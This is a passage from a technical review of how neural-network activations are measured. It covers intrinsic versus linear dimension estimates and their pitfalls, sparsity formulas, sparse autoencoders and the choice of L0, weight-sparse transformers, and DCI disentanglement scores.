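Two controls suggest that the pattern comes from training on data with real structure. In a VGG-16 with random weights, the estimated intrinsic dimension was nearly flat across layers. When Ansuini and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, the estimate grew in the second half of the network instead of falling.

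Linear dimension did not show the same pattern. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, covering 90 percent of the variance took about 200 directions, while TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 18. The linear count also varied across layers in much the same way in trained and untrained networks. Ansuini and colleagues then generated Gaussian data with the same covariance matrix as that VGG-16 layer. TwoNN's estimate for these data was two orders of magnitude higher than for the real activations, so the covariance alone could not explain the low estimate. They concluded that the activations lie on curved, low-dimensional manifolds.

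Ansuini and colleagues also found a possible reason why the estimated dimension rises in early layers. They brightened each picture in a set of handwritten digits by a random amount, which was the same for every pixel in a picture but varied widely between pictures. This stretched the cloud of inputs along one direction, and the TwoNN estimate for the inputs fell from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on the altered pictures still classified about 98 percent of them correctly. Its estimates rose in the early layers before falling, unlike those of the network trained on the original pictures. The researchers proposed that early layers remove irrelevant but dominant variation such as brightness, and that this raises the dimension.

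Varying the brightness of the pictures added a source of variation and removed none, so the true dimension of the inputs cannot have dropped by ten. The estimate dropped because brightness varied so much that a picture's nearest neighbours were those of similar brightness, and differences in shape hardly affected the ratios between distances.

### Form and meaning in language models

The gap between linear and intrinsic dimension is even wider in language models. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, tested whether the two respond to different properties of text. They generated 17-word sentences from a fixed pattern in which 12 words were chosen freely, each from its own category of 50. They then tied neighbouring words together in groups of two, three or four, which left six, four or three independent choices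 but kept the individual words equally frequent. They also made a version of each dataset with the words in each sentence shuffled.

One study ran sets of 10,000 sentences through Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia models of several sizes, and took the activations at the last word. It estimated intrinsic dimension with TwoNN and measured linear dimension as the number of directions needed to cover 99 percent of the variance. Linear dimension grew in proportion to model width and reached the thousands, while intrinsic dimension stayed in the tens at most, regardless of width.

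Both measures were higher for datasets with more independent choices, but shuffling lowered the intrinsic dimension and raised the linear one. In eight of the nine models, the linear dimension also rose with the size of the dataset after compression with gzip, a standard file-compression program that responds only to the surface of the text. In most models, the intrinsic dimension was almost unrelated to this compressed size. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues concluded that linear dimension reflects the form of the text and intrinsic dimension its meaning.

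Changes during training fit this interpretation. In the Pythia models, the drop caused by shuffling appeared after about 1,000 training steps, around when performance on language tasks began to improve. Early in training, the estimate for shuffled text depended strongly on the number of independent choices. By the end, this dependence had mostly disappeared for shuffled text but remained for coherent text.

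The results show that the two measures carry different information. It is less certain that TwoNN responds to meaning, because shuffling a sentence also changes properties unrelated to meaning, including which word comes last.

### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that the rise across early layers cannot be a rise in intrinsic dimension at all. Their argument depends on a property of the layers. A map f is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that

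|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L |x − y|

for all x and y. In other words, it never stretches a distance by more than a factor of L. Linear and convolutional layers, ReLU, pooling, residual additions and the usual normalisation layers all have this property, and so does any chain of them.

A Lipschitz map cannot raise the pointwise dimension. A map f with Lipschitz constant L sends every point within r/L of x to within r of f(x), so the ball of radius r around f(x) contains at least as much probability as the ball of radius r/L around x. If the input cloud is two-dimensional, the probability in the input ball is proportional to (r/L)², so the output probability can shrink no faster than r². In a three-dimensional cloud it would shrink as r³, which is less than any fixed multiple of r² for small enough r. The output therefore has a dimension of at most 2. The size of L doesn't affect this bound because L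 adds only the constant log L in the definition, which becomes negligible as log r goes to minus infinity.

The true dimension can only stay level or fall from the input to the output. A layer can lower it by discarding a factor, but no later layer can raise it.

Researchers already knew that the estimates are too low in high dimensions, but treated them as lower bounds whose changes might still be meaningful. Schulte and Rügamer point out that the theorem undermines this defence. If every estimate were, say, 60 percent of the true value, the estimates could not rise from layer to layer, because the true dimension cannot. The estimates do rise, so the error must change between layers by enough to reverse the direction of the curve.

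Placing pictures of different classes on separate manifolds with different dimensions would not explain the rise either, because the theorem applies at each point and so holds on each manifold. When Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension for seven ImageNet categories one at a time in ResNet-34, the estimates also rose in the early layers.

They describe the estimates as "not at all indicative" of the true dimension, which is a stronger claim than the theorem proves. The theorem rules out the true dimension rising in the early layers, but allows it to fall in the later ones. It also doesn't contradict the correlation Ansuini and colleagues found between estimated dimension and accuracy, since both are measured quantities.

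### How far off the estimates are

To measure the error directly, Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points evenly from balls of known dimension, 20 times for each dimension. Both TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator underestimated the dimension, and the error grew sharply as the true dimension increased. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in a space with more axes made little difference, so the error came from the dimension of the ball, not the number of units.

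Intrinsic dimension is hard to estimate in high-dimensional clouds because points have no close neighbours. In a ball of 100 dimensions, only one point in 2¹⁰⁰ lies within half the radius of the centre, so with 5,000 points even the nearest neighbour is a large fraction of the radius away. Density is not constant over such distances, because they extend past the edge of the cloud. Ansuini and colleagues found TwoNN accurate below about 20 dimensions and treated higher values as lower bounds. By that standard, their estimates for the last hidden layer are more trustworthy than their peak estimates, which exceed 100.

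Uneven activation sizes can greatly increase the error. Huang and colleagues generated points from a 70-dimensional distribution in which some points were much further from the centre than others. The original DANCo method estimated 22.8 dimensions. When they divided out the known differences in size, the same method estimated 71.9. Real activations also vary in size from input to input, but the true variation is unknown, so no one can remove it as accurately.

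### What drives the estimates

Schulte and Rügamer then looked for other properties that might produce the rise. They ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B and took the activations at the last token position in each layer. They computed Gride at six scales, the smallest comparing distances to the first and second neighbours and the largest comparing distances to the 32nd and 64th. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three models.

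The distances to neighbours grew as well, and in the early layers near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts. This brings the ratios between their distances closer to 1. If the first two neighbours are at distances 1.0 and 1.1, and both distances grow by 1.0, their ratio falls from 1.10 to 1.05 and the TwoNN estimate rises from about 10 to about 20.

The number of units cannot explain this growth, because every layer of these models has 4,096. The angles between the activations for different passages cannot explain it either, because they hardly changed from layer to layer. The activation vectors did get longer as the distances grew, and Schulte and Rügamer consider this a likely cause. It cannot be the whole explanation, though, because doubling every distance would leave all the ratios unchanged. In the convolutional networks they examined, the vectors tended to get shorter with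 depth, but the estimates still rose.

Schulte and Rügamer found that the intrinsic dimension estimates most closely matched the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, which is the logarithm of the eigenvalue version of effective rank. The entropy curve across layers looked much like the Gride curve in the language models, and the two matched similarly in convolutional networks and vision transformers. Schulte and Rügamer suggest reading the estimates as a sign of how widely the variance is spread over linear directions.

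Entropy alone cannot explain nearest-neighbour estimates of intrinsic dimension. In an earlier experiment, Ansuini and colleagues used Gaussian data with the same covariance matrix as the real activations, and therefore the same entropy, but its TwoNN estimate was two orders of magnitude higher. The estimate must also depend on structure that the covariance matrix does not capture. Entropy and nearest-neighbour estimates may still rise together across layers because both respond when a layer makes variance less concentrated in a few directions.

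### Do the premises hold?

The theorem requires every layer to be Lipschitz, but standard self-attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different positions, is not Lipschitz over unbounded inputs. Schulte and Rügamer reply that it is Lipschitz when the inputs are bounded, so the theorem applies on a bounded region. The objection is weak because a network in use handles activations of limited size.

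Hard switches, which some models use to send each input to one of several subnetworks, are another exception, because a tiny change in the input can change which subnetwork it reaches. But a switch with finitely many settings cuts the cloud into finitely many pieces. If the map is Lipschitz on each piece, no piece can gain dimension, and the union has the dimension of its highest-dimensional piece.

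The assumption that the data are continuous is harder to defend. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so there are only countably many prompts, and each layer can produce only countably many activation vectors. If a vector occurs with positive probability c, then the probability p(r) inside a ball of radius r around it is at least c, so log p(r) / log r tends to zero as r shrinks. Schulte and Rügamer use this to prove that the intrinsic dimension of a language model's activations is zero in every layer.

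For text, the theorem implies only that a pointwise dimension of zero stays zero. Every positive estimate is wrong as an estimate of pointwise dimension, but a researcher who reports a value of 20 is trying to measure something else, because the pointwise dimension is zero for every language model.

Digital pictures are also finite in number, so the same reasoning would give them dimension zero. Schulte and Rügamer argue that pictures are different because light varies continuously and pixel values round it off, whereas there is nothing between two words. This is a reasonable way to apply the theorem to pictures, but it ignores the finest scale of the data, so it is natural to ask what the dimension is at some larger scale.

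### Dimension at a finite scale

A layer can change the dimension measured at a given scale even when the limit at small scales stays the same. Suppose a layer stores the two factors as (a, b/10,000), and we sample 1,000 points. The points form a strip 2 units long and 0.0002 wide. Nearest neighbours are about 0.001 apart on average, almost entirely along a, so TwoNN gives a value close to 1. If the next layer multiplies the second unit by 10,000, the points fill a 2-by-2 square and the estimate rises to about 2, although the pointwise dimension is 2 in both layers. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) uses a similar argument to explain why estimates can rise with depth, especially near the input.

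Bending can raise the estimate of intrinsic dimension. A long ribbon rolled into a tight spiral still has dimension 2, but if the gap between turns is smaller than the distance between neighbouring points, many of a point's nearest neighbours will lie on other turns and the estimate will be nearer 3.

| Change to the activations | Pointwise dimension | Estimate from a finite sample |
|---|---|---|
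| Rotation, or equal scaling of all distances | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Strong stretching along one direction | Unchanged | Falls towards 1 |
| Tight folding | Unchanged | Rises when neighbours come from other folds |
| Slight noise in every unit | Rises to the number of units | Rises most at the shortest distances |

The estimate therefore contains information about the embedding that the true dimension lacks. In the strip example, it rose from 1 to 2 because the second factor, b, was almost invisible next to the first until the next layer made it equally prominent. A later layer with a limit on the size of its weights could use b much more easily after this change. So the estimate may be useful for comparing layers, as long as researchers do not call it the number of factors.

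The estimated intrinsic dimension still depends on choices unrelated to the network. Huang and colleagues compared estimators on four trained convolutional networks and found the same rise and fall in dimension with TwoNN, maximum likelihood and one version of their own method. But two versions of that method, which differed only in how they handled the angles between neighbours, gave peak values 100 to 214 dimensions apart, so the shape of the curve seems much more reliable than its height.

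Estimated dimension also depends on the choice of inputs. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, compared nouns with prepositions in the language model Qwen3-8B, using the activations at the last word of 10,000 passages for each. Nouns had a much higher estimated dimension in nearly every layer, but the comparison covered more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind and 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher estimated dimension.

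Osman and colleagues explain the reversal by counting neighbours. Activations for the same word in different contexts tend to cluster together. If each word occurs in m passages, a neighbourhood of fewer than m points can lie within one word's cluster, and the estimate then measures how that word's activations vary with context. A larger neighbourhood must include other words, so the estimate begins to measure how the words are arranged. For N passages and n different words, the change begins at n = N/k, where k is the rank of the furthest neighbour that Gride uses. They tested this formula with 1 to 10,000 different nouns, six values of k and eight language models, and the change occurred at the predicted point.

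The original comparison used k = 128. On average, each preposition occurred in more than 200 passages and each noun in about four, so the estimates for prepositions and nouns measured different things.

The peak in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B appeared at every scale and with both few and many different words, which suggests it reflects how the model organises its activations. A second, sharper peak appeared in the late layers only near the predicted change, and Osman and colleagues regard it as an artefact. Changing the scale within a single curve could also create misleading differences between layers. For example, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) used one Gride scale for the first third of the layers of the speech model WavLM and another for the rest.

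These findings also offer another explanation for the shuffling result of Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues. Their coherent sentences all ended in one of 50 job nouns, so each final word occurred about 200 times in 10,000 sentences. After shuffling, any word could come last, and most occurred there only about a dozen times. TwoNN uses only each point's two nearest neighbours, which would usually share its final word in both cases. Osman and colleagues found that when neighbours share a final word, a greater variety of final words lowers the estimate. Some of the drop that Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues attributed to lost meaning may therefore come from the change in final words. Shuffling every word except the last would show how much of the drop comes from that change.

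## Sparsity of units, of inputs and of learned dictionaries

The measures of dimension give the aligned and rotated encodings the same score, although two units are silent in the aligned encoding and none are in the rotated one. Sparsity measures are meant to capture this kind of difference. The word has at least four meanings:

- **Population sparsity:** few units are active for a given input. This is a property of a row of the activation matrix.
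- **Lifetime sparsity:** a given unit is active for few inputs. This is a property of a column.
- **Dictionary sparsity:** a few entries from a learned list of directions are enough to rebuild the activations for a given input.
- **Weight sparsity:** few of the connections between units have a weight other than zero.

### Four formulas

For one input, N units have activations with absolute values c₁ to c_N. The simplest measure of sparsity is the fraction of these values that are zero. With noisy data, researchers count values below a threshold instead.

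The other common formulas measure how unevenly the activity is distributed. Two of them depend on the ratio

q = Σc / √(Σc²)

which is 1 if only one unit is active and √N if all units are equally active. The Hoyer score rescales q to run from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one active unit):

Hoyer = (√N − q) / (√N − 1)

The Treves-Rolls measure comes from neuroscience. Its original form is the activity fraction A = q²/N, which is the square of the mean activity divided by the mean of the squares. A low value of A means a sparse response. Berkes, White and Fiser, in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, use a later version by Vinje and Gallant that reverses the direction and runs from 0 to 1:

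TR = (1 − A) / (1 − 1/N)

The quantity q² is the participation ratio with activations in place of eigenvalues, so it can be read as an effective number of active units. For the example dot at a = 0.8, b = 0.6, q² is 1.96 in the aligned encoding and 2.56 in the rotated one. The Hoyer score and TR depend only on q and N, so they always rank inputs to the same layer in the same order.

The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, depends on rank order instead. Sort the sizes from smallest to largest, so that c₍₁₎ is the smallest, and compute

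Gini = 1 − 2 Σ (c₍ₖ₎ / Σc) × (N − k + ½) / N

The four encodings score as follows. The fractions of zeros hold for almost every dot, and the other values are for the example dot.

| Population measure | Aligned | Rotated | Curved | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of zeros | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Hoyer score | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Gini index | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Treves-Rolls (TR) | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

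The gap in sparsity between the aligned and rotated encodings depends heavily on the input. For a dot at (0.8, 0), the aligned activations are (0.8, 0, 0, 0) and the rotated ones are (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), so the Hoyer scores are 1 and 0. If a and b are equal in size, the two encodings have equal scores. A layer's population sparsity is therefore usually an average over many inputs.

### Where the formulas disagree

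*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) tests fifteen measures against six criteria, most borrowed from research on inequality. Each criterion specifies how a sparsity score should respond to a particular change.

| Criterion | Change to the activations | Score should | Number of zeros | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move some activity from a stronger unit to a weaker one | Fall | Fails | Meets | Meets |
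| Scaling | Multiply every size by the same number | Stay the same | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Rising Tide | Add the same amount to every size | Fall | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Cloning | Duplicate every unit | Stay the same | Fails | Fails | Meets |
| Bill Gates | Make one unit ever more active | Rise | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Babies | Add a silent unit | Rise | Meets | Meets | Meets |

Only the Gini index met all six criteria. The number of zeros does badly because it ignores how active the active units are. Changing (0, 1, 3, 5) to (0, 2, 3, 4) spreads the activity more evenly, which lowers the Hoyer score from 0.48 to 0.33 and the Gini index from 0.47 to 0.36, but the number of zeros stays at one. Dividing the number of zeros by the number of units fixes only the failure on Cloning.

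The Hoyer score fails on Cloning, which matters when comparing layers of different widths. If every unit in (0, 1, 3, 5) gets an exact copy, the Hoyer score falls from 0.48 to 0.37, while the Gini index stays at 0.47. Cloning makes no difference when the number of units is fixed, and Hurley and Rickard concede that it is a debatable requirement for some uses. They did not test the Treves-Rolls measure, but its simple form, 1 − A, also meets all six criteria because it depends only on the standard deviation of the sizes relative to their mean. The rescaled version, TR, fails on Cloning for the same reason as the Hoyer score.

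Even the Hoyer score and the Gini index can rank two responses differently. The Gini index is higher for (0, 6, 8, 10) than for (3, 4, 4, 13), at 0.33 against 0.31. The Hoyer score is lower for the first, at 0.30 against 0.34, because it squares the activations, which gives the single large one more influence.

In practice, sparsity measures disagree most often when some units are weakly active. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) point out in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* that if a few units respond strongly and many respond faintly, the Treves-Rolls measure is near 1 while the fraction of inactive units is low. For example, (1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has no zeros but a Hoyer score of 0.97, while (1, 1, 0, 0) is half zeros and scores only 0.59.

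### When a high "sparsity" means a dense layer

Some papers use "sparsity" to mean the share of units that are active. Chou and colleagues define "activation sparsity" as the proportion of entries with magnitude above one millionth, but they say a higher value indicates more silent units. Their formula gives 1/2 for the aligned encoding and 1 for the rotated encoding, so the denser encoding has the higher "sparsity".

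The Treves-Rolls measure causes similar confusion. *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* reports A as "single-neuron sparseness", with low values for sparse responses, while *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus* uses 1 − A. The symbol for the simplest count is also ambiguous. In Hurley and Rickard's comparison, ℓ⁰ is the number of zeros, but in research on learned dictionaries, L0 is the number of nonzero entries. A reader has to check the formula before comparing two published values.

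### Dead units and divided factors

The aligned and split encodings tie on all four population measures, and they would tie for any other dot, because each input produces the sizes |a|, |b|, 0 and 0 in both, only in a different order. Hurley and Rickard assume that a sparsity measure ignores order and sign, so no such measure can distinguish the two encodings when applied to one input at a time.

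But the zeros have different causes in the two encodings. In the aligned encoding, they come from units 3 and 4, which are dead, meaning they respond to no input. Removing them loses no information, but it lowers the fraction of zeros from 1/2 to 0 and the Hoyer score of the example dot from 0.60 to 0.03. By the Babies criterion, a sparsity measure should behave this way, so a layer can score well just because many of its units are dead. In the split encoding, every unit is active for half of the inputs, and removing any unit would lose half the range of a factor.

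Lifetime sparsity distinguishes the two encodings. It applies the same formulas to the sizes of one unit's activations across many inputs. In the aligned encoding, |a| averages 1/2 and a² averages 1/3, so for unit 1, A is (1/2)² / (1/3) = 3/4 and TR is 1/4. In the split encoding, unit 1's activation size averages 1/4 and its square averages 1/6, so A is 3/8 and TR is 5/8.

| Lifetime measure | Aligned | Rotated | Curved | Split |
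|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs for which units 1 to 4 are zero | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | ½, ½, ½, ½ |
| TR, averaged over units that are not dead | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

Averaging over units hides this difference again. The average fraction of zeros is 1/2 for both the aligned and the split encoding, because the mean of a table's column averages equals the mean of its row averages. The values for individual units still distinguish the two encodings, (0, 0, 1, 1) versus (½, ½, ½, ½). The Treves-Rolls measure is undefined for a dead unit because it divides zero by zero, so researchers who use it should report the number of dead units separately.

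Berkes and colleagues note that average population and lifetime sparsity are equal if the units are statistically independent. This equality also requires many units with similar response patterns. The units of the aligned encoding are independent, but its average TR is 0.77 over inputs and 0.25 over live units.

Neuroscientists have used both kinds of sparsity to test whether the visual cortex learns to represent scenes with as few active cells as possible. If so, its responses should become sparser with experience. Berkes and colleagues recorded from 15 ferrets, ranging in age from eye opening to adulthood, while the animals watched scenes from a film. Population and lifetime sparsity both decreased with age.

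Zylberberg and DeWeese showed that this does not rule out sparse coding. In their simulations of a network that learns a sparse code for natural images, sparsity could rise or fall during training depending on how easily the units fired at the start. The network ended up with similar sparsity and similar responses either way. A change in sparsity during training is therefore weak evidence about whether the training favours sparsity.

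### How a sparse autoencoder works

A layer can look dense in its native basis and still have a sparse description along other directions. Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for finding such directions. For the activations x of one input, a sparse autoencoder computes

z = σ(E(x − d) + e)

x̂ = Vz + d

Each column of V is a direction in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. The list z has one entry per direction and gives the amount of each direction in the reconstruction x̂. The function σ sets most entries to zero. Training adjusts the tables E and V and the constants d and e to reduce

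|x − x̂|² + λ × (penalty on active entries)

so the autoencoder has to reproduce the activations accurately while using few directions. The constant λ sets the balance between the two aims. Some designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit. TopK keeps the k largest entries for each input, and BatchTopK keeps the largest entries over a whole batch, so that k is an average. Training usually also includes a term that revives dictionary entries that have stopped responding.

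L0 is the average number of non-zero entries in z. It is a population measure applied to the dictionary rather than to the layer's own units.

Suppose the dictionary for the rotated encoding contains (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 and the opposites of both. If the rows of E are these directions, the constants are zero and σ is a ReLU, the example activations (0.7, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1) become z = (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0), which are the activations of the split encoding. L0 is 2, the same as for the aligned encoding, because the dictionary's directions can rotate with the cloud. The curved encoding needs four active entries to reconstruct almost every input exactly, although a larger dictionary could approximate it with two by giving each short stretch of the bend its own direction.

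L0 can be low even when the dictionary's directions are wrong. If all four directions in this dictionary turn by 45 degrees within the plane of the cloud, L0 is still 2, but every entry mixes a and b. The traditional penalty, the sum of the entries, is even slightly lower for the mixed dictionary, averaging 0.94 against 1. This happens because a and b are active for every input, and sparse coding can separate factors when each is usually absent.

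### Choosing the number of active entries

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an autoencoder with a different L0 learns the wrong features. Researchers have usually treated L0 as a free choice, a trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction.

They tested this on artificial activations built from known features. In their smallest experiment, each of five features was present in 40 percent of inputs, so an input contained two on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another autoencoder from the correct dictionary, with L0 set to 1.8. Training moved it away from that dictionary, and the entries for the other four features each gained a component of the feature they occurred with. When the correlations were negative,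 that component was negative.

Mixing features in this way reduces the reconstruction error. Suppose an autoencoder can use only one entry per input, and features P and Q have perpendicular directions of length one. Q is present in 60 percent of the inputs that contain P, but is rare otherwise. If the entry for P points along P alone, the average squared error on inputs that contain P is 0.6. Adding 0.6 of Q's direction reduces this error to 0.24, but the entry then no longer represents P.

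A larger experiment used 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. With L0 set to 5, every entry in the trained autoencoder's dictionary was wrong, but its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. The standard way to judge these methods, comparing reconstruction error at equal sparsity, would therefore rank the correct dictionary below the wrong one. With L0 set to 18, the autoencoder also mixed features, but many entries were right. Mistakes from a low setting were also harder to undo. An autoencoder that began training with an L0 of 20 and ended at 11 learned the correct features, while one that began at 2 did not fully recover.

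Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed an indirect way to identify the right L0. They used the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary directions. Entries that mix the same features point in more similar directions, and in the artificial data this average was lowest at the true L0.

They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 entries on the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. An L0 near 200 also gave the best performance on a benchmark of over 100 tasks that test how well a few dictionary entries predict a labelled property of the text. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, even for large models, so the researchers conclude that most use too low an L0.

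The evidence is strong for the artificial data, where the correct L0 is known, but weaker for language models, where overlap and task performance agree imperfectly. For one Gemma layer, the overlap stayed low over a wide range of L0 values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the overlap measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly wrong. They also suspect that one L0 can be too low for some dictionary entries and too high for others. A single correct L0 exists only if the model's activations are sums of a definite set of features.

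### The case that sparse codes recover interpretable features

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives a three-step theoretical argument for why sparse coding should find features that people can understand. The argument applies to networks that store more features than they have units. A 2026 journal version, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, keeps the same three steps.

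The first step is to show that the activations are a linear function of the features. Suppose a picture is determined by a nonlinear process from some hidden variables, such as which objects are present. Reizinger and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a perfectly trained classification network recovers these variables up to a linear transformation. The activations are then y = Φz, where z lists the hidden variables and Φ is a fixed matrix.

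The second step recovers z from y. With fewer units than variables, infinitely many choices of z give the same y, but usually only one of them is sparse. If at most K of N variables are active at once, the theory of compressed sensing guarantees recovery with high probability when the number of units M exceeds a constant times

K log(N/K)

For a million variables with 200 active at once, this is about 1,700, ignoring the constant. Increasing the total number of variables tenfold raises it only to about 2,200, but doubling the number active at once raises it to about 3,100. The number of variables active at once therefore limits recovery much more than the total number does.

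The third step is to check the result with people, since the true variables are unknown. In a word intrusion test, a person sees words that strongly activate one entry, plus one word that does not belong, and must pick out the intruder. Klindt and colleagues cite an experiment by Faruqui and colleagues in which accuracy rose from 57 percent for ordinary word vectors to 71 percent for sparse versions. In another, by Murphy and colleagues, accuracy was 46 percent for a standard compressed representation and 92 percent for a sparse one.

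These steps do not yet amount to a proof. The theorem in the first step assumes as many units as hidden variables, while the second step is needed only because there are fewer units than variables. The theorem also assumes dense variables, whereas compressed sensing assumes sparse ones. Finally, the guarantee applies when Φ is known, but a researcher has to learn the dictionary from the activations.

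Klindt and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and add one about sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder computes z in a single pass of one linear step and one simple nonlinear step, and O'Neill and colleagues proved that this is too simple to achieve the best possible recovery. Slower methods that search for the sparsest z separately for each input can do better. A poor dictionary may therefore be due to the autoencoder's limits rather than a lack of sparse features in the network.

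The human tests have a weakness too, because the right answer can depend on context. Among "apple", "orange" and "android", the intruder is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if the topic is operating systems. The experiments support the claim that sparse codes are easier to interpret than dense ones, but they do not show that the codes match the variables the network uses.

### Sparse weights

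A different approach is to train the network so that its own units are easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by keeping only the largest weights in each of a language model's weight matrices after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activity to about 1 in 4 units in most parts of the network, a much milder constraint.

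The four encodings suggest why this might help. To read factor a alone, the next layer needs one non-zero weight if the encoding is aligned or curved, but two if it is rotated or split. Limiting the number of non-zero weights therefore favours storing each factor in a single unit. The fraction of zeros instead groups the aligned encoding with the split one, so sparse weights and sparse activations do not favour all the same layouts.

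Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the model as possible while keeping its performance at a set level. The part that remained, called a circuit, had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuit from an ordinary model with the same training loss. Performance on a task fell severely when they removed its circuit and kept the rest of the model.

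The circuit for closing strings had only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detected quotation marks, and another was positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later part of the model found the opening mark and copied its type. For another task, the researchers found that the model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging over the preceding text. They correctly predicted that very long lists would cause errors. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same errors.

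Sparser weights also produced sparser activations in the residual stream, the running total that a transformer's layers read from and add to. Its entries are rarely exactly zero, so the researchers measured their kurtosis, Σc⁴ / (Σc²)², which is high when a few entries dominate. This measure meets only three of Hurley and Rickard's six criteria, and in their simulations it barely rose until nearly all entries were zero, so it may miss moderate changes in sparsity.

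The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. For a model of fixed size, sparser weights made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights had smaller circuits and was more capable. On more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions. The researchers chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of work.

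A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines whether single weights can be explained without first choosing a task. It compares a weight-sparse model trained on code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the dense models. The restriction to non-zero weights is important because a zero weight is trivial to explain, and counting zeros would make a model with 999 of them in every 1,000 weights look almost fully understood.

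## Disentanglement: whether separate factors are stored separately

Linear dimension, intrinsic dimension and sparsity depend only on the activation matrix, so they cannot show which unit carries which factor. To measure disentanglement, a researcher also needs the value of each factor for each input. Those values are easy to get for artificial pictures, where the researcher sets the factors, and much harder for photographs or text.

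Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, divide disentanglement into three properties:

- **Modularity:** each unit stores only one factor.
- **Compactness:** each factor sits in only one unit.
- **Explicitness:** each factor is easy to read out from the activations.

The split encoding is modular but not compact, because every unit responds to one factor but each factor needs two units. Carbonneau and colleagues consider modularity more important in practice, since many factors do not fit well into one unit. For example, if a single unit stores an angle, its activation jumps at the end of every full turn, whereas the activations of two units that store the sine and cosine change smoothly.

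### The DCI scores

*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) proposed a score for each property and named the scores disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). The method trains a predictor to estimate each factor from the activations, then examines how much the predictor relies on each unit. Let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of unit i for predicting factor j, with K factors and D units.

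For modularity, divide each unit's importances by their sum to get shares Pᵢⱼ, and compute

modularity of unit i = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

A unit's score is 1 if the unit matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score weights each unit by its share of the total importance, so dead units don't affect it.

For compactness, divide the importances for each factor by their sum to get shares Qᵢⱼ, and compute

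compactness of factor j = 1 + Σᵢ Qᵢⱼ log_D Qᵢⱼ

A factor's score is 1 if only one unit contributes to predicting it and 0 if all units contribute equally. The overall score is the average over factors. Informativeness is based on the prediction error.

Suppose the predictor is linear, the importance of a unit is the size of its weight, and redundant units share importance equally. The four encodings then score as follows:

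- Aligned: a = u₁ and b = u₂, so modularity and compactness are both 1.
- Rotated: a = (u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄)/2 and b = (u₁ − u₂ + u₃ − u₄)/2. Every unit is equally important for both factors, so both scores are 0.
- Curved: units 3 and 4 are no help to a linear predictor, so both scores are 1.
- Split: a = u₁ − u₂ and b = u₃ − u₄. Each unit serves one factor, so modularity is 1. Each factor draws equally on two of the four units, so compactness is 1 − log₄ 2 = 1/2.

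The prediction error is zero in all four cases, so the encodings tie on informativeness.

### How the predictor changes the scores

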